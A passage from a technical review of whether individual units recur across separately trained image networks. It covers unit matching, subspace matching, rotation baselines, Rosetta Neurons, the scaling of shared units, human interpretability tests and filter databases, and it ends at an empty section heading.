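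Correlation captures only linear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's, whether or not the relation is linear. The results were much the same. For example, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer did not change.

Many units had a good best match but a poor one-to-one partner, like A2 in the example above. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may represent the same features with different numbers of units, such as six units for faces in one network and five in the other.

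Two networks can also represent the same features with the same number of units even though no unit in one exactly matches a unit in the other. Suppose that, leaving out the ReLU, each unit's activation varies with the angle θ of a stroke as cos 2(θ − φ), where φ is the unit's preferred angle. One network has units that prefer 0° and 45°, and the other has units that prefer 22.5° and 67.5°. If all angles are equally common, no two units from different networks correlate above 0.71. Yet the 22.5° unit equals the sum of the 0° and 45° units divided by √2, and a similar weighted sum of those two units gives the 67.5° unit. The two pairs are different axes for the same subspace, which is the set of all responses that weighted sums of either pair can produce.

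Li and colleagues looked for shared subspaces by predicting each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a reasonable prediction. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted almost as well as all 256. They concluded that small groups of units cover similar subspaces in both networks, although the individual units differ.

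The method did not work well in the third to fifth layers. Even without a penalty, the prediction error there was 0.43 to 0.48, hardly better than the roughly 0.5 with the strongest penalty. Li and colleagues did not know why. The features in these layers may differ between networks, or the procedure may have failed to find the right weights.

### Matching groups of units by their span

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced these separate techniques with one definition. A unit's activation vector lists its activations on all the probe images. The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activation vectors. The next layer receives only weighted sums of the units' activations, so two groups with the same span can supply it with exactly the same information.

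A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if each can reconstruct the other's units closely enough:

```
distance(x, span of Y) ≤ ε × length(x)   for every unit x in X
distance(y, span of X) ≤ ε × length(y)   for every unit y in Y
```

The tolerance ε is 0 for an exact match, and larger values allow more error. From this, Wang and colleagues define two quantities.

The maximum match is the largest match in a layer. The algorithm for finding it starts with all of the layer's units in both networks and deletes any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reconstruct. Each deletion may make other units impossible to reconstruct, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more units to delete. The share of units left is the layer's similarity score.

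A simple match is one that cannot be formed by combining smaller matches. In an example from Wang and colleagues with two probe images, one network has units with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has units with (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two (1, 0) units form a simple match. The other two units don't match each other, because neither vector is a multiple of the other. But all four units together form a second simple match, since (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0) and (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1). If two networks learned the same features unit by unit, most simple matches would contain one unit from each.

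Wang and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five random starts for each experiment. In most convolutional layers, very few units belonged to the maximum match, and in deep networks the score was close to zero. It was often higher near the input and output. They attribute the agreement near the output to accurate networks having to give similar answers. Near the input, they point out, both networks receive the same pixels and process them through filters with few weights. Even in these layers, they found few small simple matches. They concluded that almost no single unit, or small group of units, learns a similar representation in both networks.

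They were unsure whether this meant that the networks learn different representations, in which case interpreting one network would teach us little about the next, or that matching subspaces is a poor way to measure similarity.

### How far the two studies conflict

Part of the disagreement is about how close a match has to be. For a group of one unit in each network, Wang and colleagues' condition depends only on the angle between the two activation vectors. If the cosine of that angle is c, the relative error is √(1 − c²), so the pair matches only if

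```
c ≥ √(1 − ε²)
```

The cosine has to be at least 0.87 with ε = 0.5 and at least 0.95 with ε = 0.3. It equals the correlation if each unit's average activation is subtracted first. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but the comparison is close enough to be useful. A pair with a correlation of 0.7 is well above the threshold in Li and colleagues' table but would probably not count as a match under Wang and colleagues' criterion.

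Li and colleagues' predictions might not pass this test either. Without a penalty, their first-layer error was 0.17. If an error of 0.5 means nothing was predicted, this leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. That is a relative error of roughly 0.58, so the average first-layer unit would fail with ε = 0.5. Wang and colleagues also require reconstruction in both directions, whereas Li and colleagues predicted in one direction at a time.

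The studies conflict over the early layers. Li and colleagues' best pairs had correlations near 1 and should pass even a strict test, so Wang and colleagues should have found more small matches near the input. The architectures may explain the difference. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels, enough for a recognisable edge or set of stripes, while one in VGG covers only 3 by 3. In both studies, most units in the middle layers have no close counterpart in another run.

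### Comparisons with untrained networks

Some agreement between networks does not come from learning. Wang and colleagues noticed that even two untrained networks were somewhat similar, and attributed this to the networks' starting weights coming from the same random distribution.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) made this comparison in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by pairing units one-to-one. They trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, the widest with 32 times as many units per layer as the narrowest. The average correlation between paired units hardly changed with width, although in theory two infinitely wide networks would match perfectly because chance differences in their starting weights would average out. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

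Given this result, a moderate correlation between trained networks is not, by itself, evidence of a shared learned feature. The trained networks may still have learned something in common. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a random filter probably responds mainly to the brightness of its patch, and two such filters can easily correlate. Training may replace these filters with more specific ones that are harder to match.

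The largest recent study, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025), found the opposite. It compared pairs of ResNets and VGG networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights, and their one-to-one scores were consistently higher than those between untrained networks. The scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. It's unclear why the two studies disagree. Kapoor and colleagues used different training images and mostly larger networks, and they measured each unit only at the centre of the image. Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers, which could hide differences between layers.

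### Comparisons with rotated axes

A second null baseline is to rotate one network's axes at random. If two networks share only subspaces, this should not change how well their units match. Khosla and Williams tried this on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The match got steadily worse as they increased the rotation, in both an early and a late layer.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on every convolutional layer of their ImageNet networks. The ranges below run from the lowest layer to the highest, and the last column gives the advantage of the original units relative to the rotated score:

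| Network | Score with original units | Score with rotated axes | Advantage of original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10 to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3 to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22 to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42 to 90% |

The original units matched better than rotated axes in every layer, so these networks share individual units to some extent, not only subspaces. This is the best evidence here that units recur when training starts from different random weights. However, rotated axes scored as high as 0.74 in one layer of ResNet50, so a high score alone does not show that units recur. The original units' advantage was also smaller in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and in ResNet50 it disappeared in at least one layer.

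Kapoor and colleagues suggest the ReLU may be responsible. A layer with two ReLU units can produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), but rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one of the values negative, which a ReLU can't output. The only rotations or reflections that never produce a negative value are those that just reorder the units.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues supports the idea that the ReLU makes the axes matter. They rotated a layer's values before the non-linear function, froze the layer and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layer had random weights. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that AlexNet recovered almost completely from a rotation, but they rotated the activations after the ReLU, where later weights can undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues concluded that networks can't use just any set of axes, but that more than one set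 works equally well.

Kapoor and colleagues found no advantage for the original axes in vision transformers. They tested the class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches, rather than the hidden neurons of the MLPs, where Mohan and colleagues found orientation-selective units. The result therefore does not show whether those neurons recur between training runs.

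In transformers trained on text, individual units match slightly better across models than randomly rotated axes do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.27 between the best-matched units of different language models, and 0.25 after a random rotation. Two training runs of the same model matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about the same amount.

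Brown and colleagues also copied the early layers of one network into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Copying just two blocks considerably raised the correlation between the networks' later units, in both a modern convolutional network and a vision transformer. Some of the mismatch in later layers therefore seems to start in the early ones. This is a further reason not to treat networks fine-tuned from the same weights as independent.

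### Which units recur

Averages over a layer can hide a few units that recur reliably. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a score for individual units from research on the language model GPT-2. The score is a unit's highest correlation with any unit in another training run, minus its highest correlation with that run's units after a random rotation. A stroke detector with a high score would match a unit in the other run more closely than a shared subspace alone could explain.

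Units with a clear meaning may recur more often than the averages suggest. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared four networks trained on photographs and found, in all twelve comparisons, that more selective units tended to have closer best matches in the other networks. The networks differed in more than their starting weights, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of changing those weights, but it gives some reason to expect stroke and curve detectors to recur more often than the average unit.

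None of these studies matched single units between digit networks. The closest result is Pearce and colleagues' finding that the leading eigenvectors for each digit recur, but these are directions rather than units. It's hard to predict how well digit units would match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks should agree strongly when they find minimal solutions to hard tasks, and MNIST is an easy task that many different sets of units could solve. But Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the agreement between whole layers appears in the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levels off. They attribute this agreement mainly to the images and the architecture rather than the task. If the same is true of single units, the uniformity of digit images might make digit networks agree closely with each other but have little in common with networks trained on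 photographs.

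## Matching units across architectures, training goals and sizes

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found that some units recur across networks with different architectures and training goals, even though many middle-layer units have no close counterpart in a second training run of the same architecture. They searched all layers of each network for the best-matching units, whereas Li and colleagues had compared each layer with the same layer of another network.

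### Eight networks trained for different purposes

| Network | Type | Training goal | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | Label photographs | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Give similar outputs for different crops of one photograph | ImageNet |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer | Same as DINO-ResNet50 | ImageNet |
| MAE | Transformer | Restore hidden patches | ImageNet |
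| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Match images with captions | WebImageText |
| BigGAN | Mainly convolutional | Generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | Mainly convolutional | Generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | Mainly convolutional | Generate images | LSUN photographs of cats or horses |

The last three are generators, which turn a list of random numbers into an image. A generator takes no image as input, so Dravid and colleagues couldn't show it photographs. Instead, they recorded its activations while it produced 1,600 images, then showed those images to one of the five recognition networks. Every comparison was between a generator and a recognition network. The researchers couldn't compare two generators directly because it is hard to make both produce the same image.

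Convolutional channels and transformer neurons both produce a map of activations. The maps differ in size, so the researchers used bilinear interpolation to enlarge the smaller one to match the larger. This fills each new position with an average of the nearest values, weighted towards the closer ones. A position halfway between neighbouring values of 0 and 8, for example, gets 4. They then calculated one correlation over all positions in all images. If the maps measure 14 by 14, the correlation for 1,600 images covers 313,600 pairs of activations.

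Including positions makes the comparison stricter. A unit for cats' ears and a unit for cats' tails respond to many of the same photographs, but in different places, so their maps correlate poorly. Features that occur side by side can still be confused.

The researchers selected shared units in three steps:

1. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the five units in the other network that correlated with it most.
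2. They kept a generator unit only if it had such a partner in every recognition network in the comparison.
3. They merged generator units that were among each other's five closest matches within the generator, since several units may respond to, say, faces.

The search covered all layers, so it could find matches at different depths. In one set of matches, the unit for the colour red is in layer 0 of DINO-ViT and layer 1 of MAE. Another pair is in layers 8 and 11.

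### About 50 shared concepts

The selection typically left about 50 groups of units, which Dravid and colleagues call concepts. For images of tench, a fish usually photographed in an angler's hands, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, skin tone, shading and contours. Networks compared on cat images shared units for noses, ears and contours.

The contour units are the most similar to a digit network's stroke detectors. But the researchers didn't test them with drawn shapes, so we don't know whether they respond most strongly to a particular angle or curvature, as unit 3b:379 does.

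Fifty concepts is also a small number for networks of this size. DINO-ViT and MAE each have 36,864 MLP neurons, so even if every concept covers several of them, the great majority do not have a match in every other network. This fits the poor matches that Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found in middle layers.

The ImageNet concepts come from one class at a time, which makes some matches easier. On images of anglers, a unit for hands and a unit for any kind of skin would often respond in the same places. Dravid and colleagues warn about such correlations. In their images of briards, a breed of dog, two matched units seemed to respond to tongues, but in one image with no visible tongue, both responded where it would normally be. The match may well be genuine, since both units responded to the same spot even without a tongue there, but "tongue" is probably the wrong label.

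The researchers also used the shared units to control what a generator produced. They lowered the activations of one or two units in a target activation map, then searched for random input numbers that would make the generator produce that map. This removed the beer from a glass and food from a plate. The result suggests that the units are closely tied to those objects, but the method isn't a clean ablation, because changing the random numbers can change other units too.

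In one experiment, the researchers gave sketches and cartoons to a recognition network, then searched for generated photographs that produced similar activation maps in the shared units. The photographs kept the pose and layout of the drawings. This suggests that at least some shared units respond to line drawings much as they do to photographs, although most of these networks learned from photographs. The evidence is a few examples and doesn't show which units were responsible.

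Dravid and colleagues didn't report how many matches untrained networks would produce, although the matching rule always yields some pairs.

### How the number of shared units grows

In June 2026, Dravid, Bahri, Efros and Gandelsman supplied null baselines and studied much larger networks in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared only MLP neurons in transformers. The recognition networks were from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families; Pixio learns by restoring hidden parts of images. The generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues had been unable to find shared units in diffusion models, and suspected that the noisy image at each step mattered more than any one unit. The 2026 study used diffusion models that need only one step.

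The team matched networks of similar size on 50,000 generated images. They accepted a pair only if each unit was the other's single closest match. Across networks of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the number of shared units followed a power law:

```
shared units = c × N^α
```

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two networks, and c is a constant that depends on the model families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If it is 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four, times as many shared units. Their share of all units therefore falls to 4/10, or 40 per cent, of what it was. The result is fairly sensitive to the exponent:

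| Exponent | Shared units after tenfold growth | Share of all units, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The power law fits the data closely, with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But each curve for vision models has only three to five points (three for DINOv2), and the longer curves switch to a different family of generator for each of the two largest sizes. I therefore trust any particular exponent less than the finding that the number of shared units grows more slowly than the network.

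A cleaner test, on language models, supports the slower growth. The team compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their training run, so the data and the amount of training were the same at every size:

| Neurons per model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share of neurons after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
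| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here is about 0.68. The Pythia model with 36,864 neurons also had 2,672 matches with GPT-2, which came from another developer and was trained on different text. That is only 15 per cent fewer than it had with a second training run of the same Pythia model. If vision networks behave similarly, most of the units that reappear when the starting weights change would also reappear in a different model family. This is only a guess, because the study didn't make this comparison for vision networks.

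The law doesn't hold for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, where the number of shared units did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to those from earlier in training, and the team suspect this changes how features are arranged among units. So the number of shared units depends on the training method as well as the images and network size.

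### What the null baselines rule out

The team repeated the matching on untrained vision and language networks. They found few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size. This rules out the simplest objection, that larger networks have more matches only because they have more units to choose from.

The other baseline used the trained networks but shuffled one network's activations, so its response to one patch was compared with the other network's response to an unrelated patch. Each unit kept the same set of activation values, including any rare extremes. The number of matches fell to between about 20 and 100. The matches therefore depend on the two networks responding to the same things, or at least at the same places.

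Units in two networks could match simply because both respond mainly at the edge of an image, whatever the image shows. Shuffling every patch removes these matches along with those based on content. Shuffling whole images while keeping each patch in its original position would show how many matches are due to position alone.

Neither baseline uses rotated axes, which Kapoor and colleagues used to distinguish shared units from shared subspaces. Without that test, we can't tell how many matches depend on features having their own units.

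Using generated images seems less of a problem. The team compared OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on real photographs and on generated images. The generated images gave about 93 per cent as many matches as the photographs, and the two sets of matches had an intersection over union of about 0.8.

### Why some features might get their own units

The team explain the power law with a model of how features compete for units. They rank features by how much they help a network perform its task, and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank r:

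```
importance of feature r ∝ r^(−β),   with β > 1
```

If β is 2, the tenth feature is worth a hundredth as much as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score, s, measured on the unit that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variation in that unit's activation due to the feature, divided by the variation due to everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation.

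The model assumes that there are always more features than units, so a network can't isolate all of them. It treats training as dividing a limited budget of isolation among the features:

```
maximise   Σ importance × log(1 + s)
subject to Σ s ≤ κN
```

The constant κ sets the budget per neuron. The logarithm means that each further increase in isolation is worth less. Raising a feature's score from 0 to 1 adds as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The best division is

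```
s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1   for features ranked above r₀
s = 0                for the rest
```

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). With β = 2, a network needs about four times as many neurons to double it. The scores below follow from a cut-off of 10 in the smaller network and 20 in the larger one:

| Feature's rank | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation with about four times as many neurons |
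|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A network with a score of 0 may still have the feature, spread over many units. But different networks are likely to mix such features in different ways, so their units won't match. If units that score above 1 count as shared, the smaller network has seven and the larger one has 14. Four times as many neurons give twice as many shared units, so the exponent, 1/β, is 0.5. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

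This explanation is plausible, but the exponent is not strong evidence for it because the team did not measure the importance of real features, so β can take whatever value fits. They also simulated activations with the predicted isolation scores and recovered the expected exponents, which confirms that the matching procedure can detect the pattern but not that real networks divide their units this way. A more useful prediction is that shared units should become more selective as networks grow, as the fifth feature does in the table.

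### How closely the pairs correlate

Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 study reports a typical correlation between matched units, and the selection rule doesn't require a minimum. The 2026 model does imply one. If a feature has isolation scores of s and s′ in two networks, and everything else in the two units is unrelated, the correlation is

```
correlation = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))
```

Two scores of 1 give a correlation of 0.5, two scores of 3 give 0.75, and two scores of 15 give 0.94. Shared pairs in the model should therefore correlate above 0.5, though this holds only within the model.

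The Rosetta Neurons results are hard to compare with those of Li and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, because we don't know what share of Rosetta Neurons would count as matches in either study. Some may be near copies, and others may only have broadly related responses.

### Shared units become more selective

To test the prediction about selectivity, the 2026 team used GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, to judge thousands of units. For each unit, they gave it the 20 images with the highest average activation, along with maps of where the unit responded, and asked whether one visual feature explained all 20. At each size of OpenCLIP, they tested five sets of 100 shared units and five sets of 100 other units.

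As network size increased, GPT-5.4 judged a larger proportion of the shared units, and a smaller proportion of the other units, to respond to a single feature. The team call this the Neuron Polarization Effect and found the same pattern in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models.

They also tested whether GPT-5.4's descriptions helped predict activations. After it had seen a unit's top 20 images, they gave it ten more, five of which strongly activated the unit. It sorted 79 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is reasonably good, but the test was easy because the other five images came from the less activating half of the collection. It would not detect a label that was slightly too broad or too narrow.

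Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions also have similar top images, which makes me doubt the absolute percentages. It casts less doubt on the difference between shared and other units, since GPT-5.4 judged both groups in the same way. A bigger problem for our purposes is that the team chose images by averaging each unit's activation over all patches. This favours images where a feature such as grass or stripes covers a large area. A unit that responds strongly to one short curve could have a low average, so the images may represent small shape detectors badly.

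Excess kurtosis, a measure that doesn't rely on a language model, gave a similar result. It is high when a unit's activation is usually near its average but occasionally far from it, as we might expect of a unit that responds to one uncommon feature. In OpenCLIP, kurtosis rose with model size among shared units and stayed roughly flat or fell among the others. However, rare extreme activations also strongly influence correlations, so the matching procedure may favour units with high kurtosis whatever they respond to.

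### Units in larger networks are no easier for people to interpret

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), found that people don't find larger networks easier to interpret. We might expect them to if shared units become clearer as networks grow. The study tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), including several ResNets, a DenseNet and two vision transformers. Two of the nine had learned from 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

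The experiment used 84 units from each network, each chosen by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

People were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not more interpretable. People did worse on every network tested with images from activation maximisation instead of example photographs.

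The 80 per cent figure depends on an easy choice between the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNets with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation and the opposite end. People did much worse, and with synthetic examples they did little better than chance. They could recognise what a unit responded to most strongly, but understood much less of its ordinary behaviour.

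### Whether the two results conflict

Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units generally, while the 2026 team separated out a group that makes up less and less of the network. Both results could therefore be correct. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Smaller network | Ten times as many units |
|---|---|---|
| Shared units, as a share of all units | 10% | 4% |
| Shared units with one clear feature | 60% | 80% |
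| Other units with one clear feature | 30% | 29% |
| All units with one clear feature | 33% | 31% |

The shared units are much clearer in the larger network, even though its units are slightly less clear on average. A random sample of 84 units from each network would include about eight shared units in the smaller network and three in the larger one, too few to affect the average much. Zimmermann and colleagues found large differences between units in the same network, which is consistent with a group of them being unusually clear.

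But this only shows that the results are compatible. The studies' network sizes barely overlap, since Zimmermann and colleagues' largest network is about as big as the smallest in the 2026 study. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

The two tests also measure different things. A polysemantic unit can score well in the human test. If a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, the nine examples may show both, so a participant who sees a new photograph of a car can choose correctly. GPT-5.4 should reject the same unit because no single feature explains the examples. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how well people could interpret it, which makes the kurtosis result weaker evidence that shared units are easier for people to understand.

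*Complete or Sparse* supports the link between interpretability and recurrence more directly, because its more selective units had closer matches in every comparison. The best way to settle whether the link holds would be to give the human test to shared and unshared units from the same network, and repeat this with networks of several sizes.

### Photographs, digits and mechanisms

All the vision networks in these studies learned from photographs or similar images. Some of those trained on captioned images may have seen handwriting, but none learned only from digits. The matches therefore show that a unit can recur despite changes in architecture and training goal, but the studies didn't test whether it would recur in a network trained on handwritten digits instead of photographs.

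The theories don't settle this either. The 2026 model assumes that a network always has more features to represent than it has units. This is reasonable for networks trained on photographs, but a digit network with hundreds of units may have more units than useful features, and the model makes no prediction for that case.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit will represent exactly one underlying feature if activations can't be negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as many units as features. Two such networks would then have the same units, possibly in a different order. Zhou and Klindt compare their setting to MNIST, where a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. But the theorem also requires fewer features than classes, so with ten digits it covers at most nine features, far too few for a full set of strokes at different angles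 and positions.

The matching method would also be harder to apply to digit networks. A unit in a fully connected layer has one activation per image rather than a spatial map, so we can't check whether two units respond to the same place in the image. Units that detect different parts of a 5 would often be active on the same images and could easily be matched by mistake.

Even a close match shows only that two units have similar activations, and their roles may still differ. For example, a unit for red in a recognition network responds to red pixels in its input, whereas the matched unit in a generator is active before the image exists and helps to make it red.

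Some evidence suggests that shared units matter to the output, but it comes from a language model. When the 2026 team set the 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia to zero, the model's predictions became much worse than when they zeroed an equal number of other neurons from the same layers. They reported no such test for vision networks.

Units in two recognition networks can also produce the same response using different features. One contour unit might combine edge detectors, while another might rely on high-low frequency detectors. In photographs, an object's outline often has both an edge and a change in blur, so the two units would respond in the same places and could count as a match. On a handwritten digit, probably only the unit that combines edge detectors would respond.

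## Comparing and transplanting filters across datasets

To match units by their activations, researchers need images that suit both networks, but an ImageNet photograph is unlike anything a digit network was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the weights directly. They can also transplant filters, which means copying them from one network into another, freezing them so that training can't change them, and training the remaining weights on new images. If the second network does well, the filters are useful for images they weren't trained on.

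### A database of 1.46 billion filters

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collects 1,464,797,156 filters, each 3 by 3, from 647 convolutional networks trained on 71 datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper sorted the datasets into 16 visual categories, such as natural scenes, handwriting and medical scans. More than half of the networks were ImageNet classifiers. The researchers trained some of the others themselves, including 18 architectures on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

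The researchers divided each filter by its largest weight, ignoring the sign, so that only its shape mattered. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which the filters vary most, then the perpendicular pattern along which they vary most after that, and so on up to nine. Every filter is an exact mixture of these patterns:

```
filter = average filter + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + ... + c₉v₉
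```

The v's are patterns shared by all filters, and the c's are the amounts of each pattern in a particular filter. For example, if v₁ were a vertical stroke, a filter with a large positive c₁ would resemble a stroke detector.

To compare two groups of filters, Gavrikov and Keuper made a histogram of each coefficient in each group and calculated a drift:

```
D = Σ aᵢ × [KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ, Pᵢ)]
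KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))
```

Here Pᵢ(x) is the share of filters in the first group whose i-th coefficient falls in bin x of the histogram, Qᵢ(x) is the same for the second group, and aᵢ is the share of the total variation that pattern i accounts for. A pattern adds nothing to the drift if its two histograms are identical. Suppose instead that each histogram has two bins, and that one group's filters are split evenly between them while the other group has three quarters in the first and one quarter in the second. With natural logarithms, the two KL terms are about 0.14 and 0.13, so a pattern that accounts for 40 per cent of the variation adds about 0.11 to the drift.

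When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the drift stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, it stayed below 0.026. Drift was also low between most visual categories, and they concluded that it is mostly independent of the images a network learns from. In an earlier analysis of 391 networks, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), they found the largest drift between individual architectures.

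### Why the handwriting networks stood out

Handwriting was one of the exceptions. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to the size of the networks rather than the images. All of their handwriting networks were much larger than the task required. On MNIST, for example, a 9-layer ResNet labelled 99.67 per cent of the test digits correctly, and a 152-layer ResNet labelled 99.58 per cent. Oversized networks tend to have degenerate layers, where many filters are close to zero or nearly copies of each other. The coefficients of such filters cluster around a few values, which creates spikes in the histograms and raises the drift regardless of the other filters' shapes.

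This explanation is plausible, but their check did not confirm it. They removed the layers that counted as degenerate and repeated the analysis, and found no clear relation between a group's share of degenerate layers and its drift. They suspect their thresholds for degeneration were poorly chosen.

The categories also make the question harder to answer, because Gavrikov and Keuper filed their Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under natural images, alongside hundreds of ImageNet classifiers of more suitable size. The handwriting and natural categories therefore differ in network size as well as subject. Comparing one architecture trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 would separate these factors better, since all three networks would be oversized. Gavrikov and Keuper found negligible drift between ResNets trained on different images, but that comparison excluded their deliberately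 oversized networks, which include every MNIST network in the database.

### Similar filters, different units

A unit has a separate filter for each input channel, and its role depends on which filter goes with which channel. Even zero drift would therefore not show that two networks contain the same units.

Suppose a layer receives two channels, one that detects vertical strokes and one that detects horizontal strokes. We also have two filters, one with positive weights along its top row and one with positive weights along its bottom row. A unit that applies the top filter to the vertical channel and the bottom filter to the horizontal channel responds to a vertical stroke above a horizontal one, as in an L. If we swap the filters, the unit responds to a horizontal stroke above a vertical one, as in a T. Both units use the same two filters, so they can't be distinguished using the database.

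The exception is the first layer of a network trained on greyscale images, where there is only one input channel, so each filter is a whole unit. But this layer hardly affects the statistics. In the AlexNet that Gavrikov and Keuper trained on MNIST, only 64 of the 249,920 filters are in the first layer.

The drift measure also compares each coefficient separately. Two groups could have the same histograms for c₁ and c₂ even if high values of both occur together in one group and never in the other. Low drift is therefore good evidence that networks use similar components, but weak evidence that they combine them into the same detectors.

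### Weight patterns shared by photograph networks

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, studied filters and also how networks combine channels. For each layer of a VGG network, they first calculated the covariance of the filter weights, which describes how the weights at any two positions vary together, and found its eigenvectors, the main patterns of variation. From the second layer onwards, nearly the same patterns appeared at every depth. These patterns also recurred with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels across, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

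It even recurred, slightly distorted, when they trained a network on ImageNet with random labels. Those labels had nothing to do with the images, so the network could not learn what a dog or a wheel looks like. Shared filter patterns can therefore appear in networks trained on very different tasks, and they are weak evidence of what the units detect.

Guth and Ménard then built a network with five of these patterns and their negatives as fixed filters, so that it learned only how to combine channels. It kept most of the original accuracy. The channels of two networks are not in the same order, so before comparing the learned combinations, they ran images through both networks and found the rotation A (which may include reflections) that brought one layer's activations closest to the other's. A unit with weights w in the first network then corresponds to a unit with weights Aw in the second.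 This part of the study does therefore rely on images, although the final comparison is between weights.

They scored the similarity of the two sets of aligned weights as follows:

```
similarity = (observed − rotated) / (resampled − rotated)
```

"Observed" is the overlap between the two covariances, "rotated" is the overlap after randomly rotating one of them, and "resampled" is the overlap expected between two samples from the same distribution. A score of 0 means the covariances overlap no more than they would after a random rotation, and 1 means they overlap as much as expected for two samples from the same distribution.

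Networks trained on different photograph collections had similar channel weights over a range of layers, even for two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with none in common. The similarity faded with depth. The similarity score was only about 0.2 between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. So the task affects the channel weights much more than it affects the filter patterns.

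This is better evidence for shared features than the filter database provides, but it concerns whole populations of units. Let h be a filter that detects a left-right difference in brightness and v one that detects a top-bottom difference. One layer has the filters h, −h, v and −v. Another has only the diagonal edge detectors (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2, and their negatives. The two layers have the same covariance but no filters in common. In the same way, two networks could agree perfectly by this measure without having any curve detectors in common. Guth and Ménard used only photographs, so their results don't show whether digit networks share these patterns.

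### Freezing layers and retraining the rest

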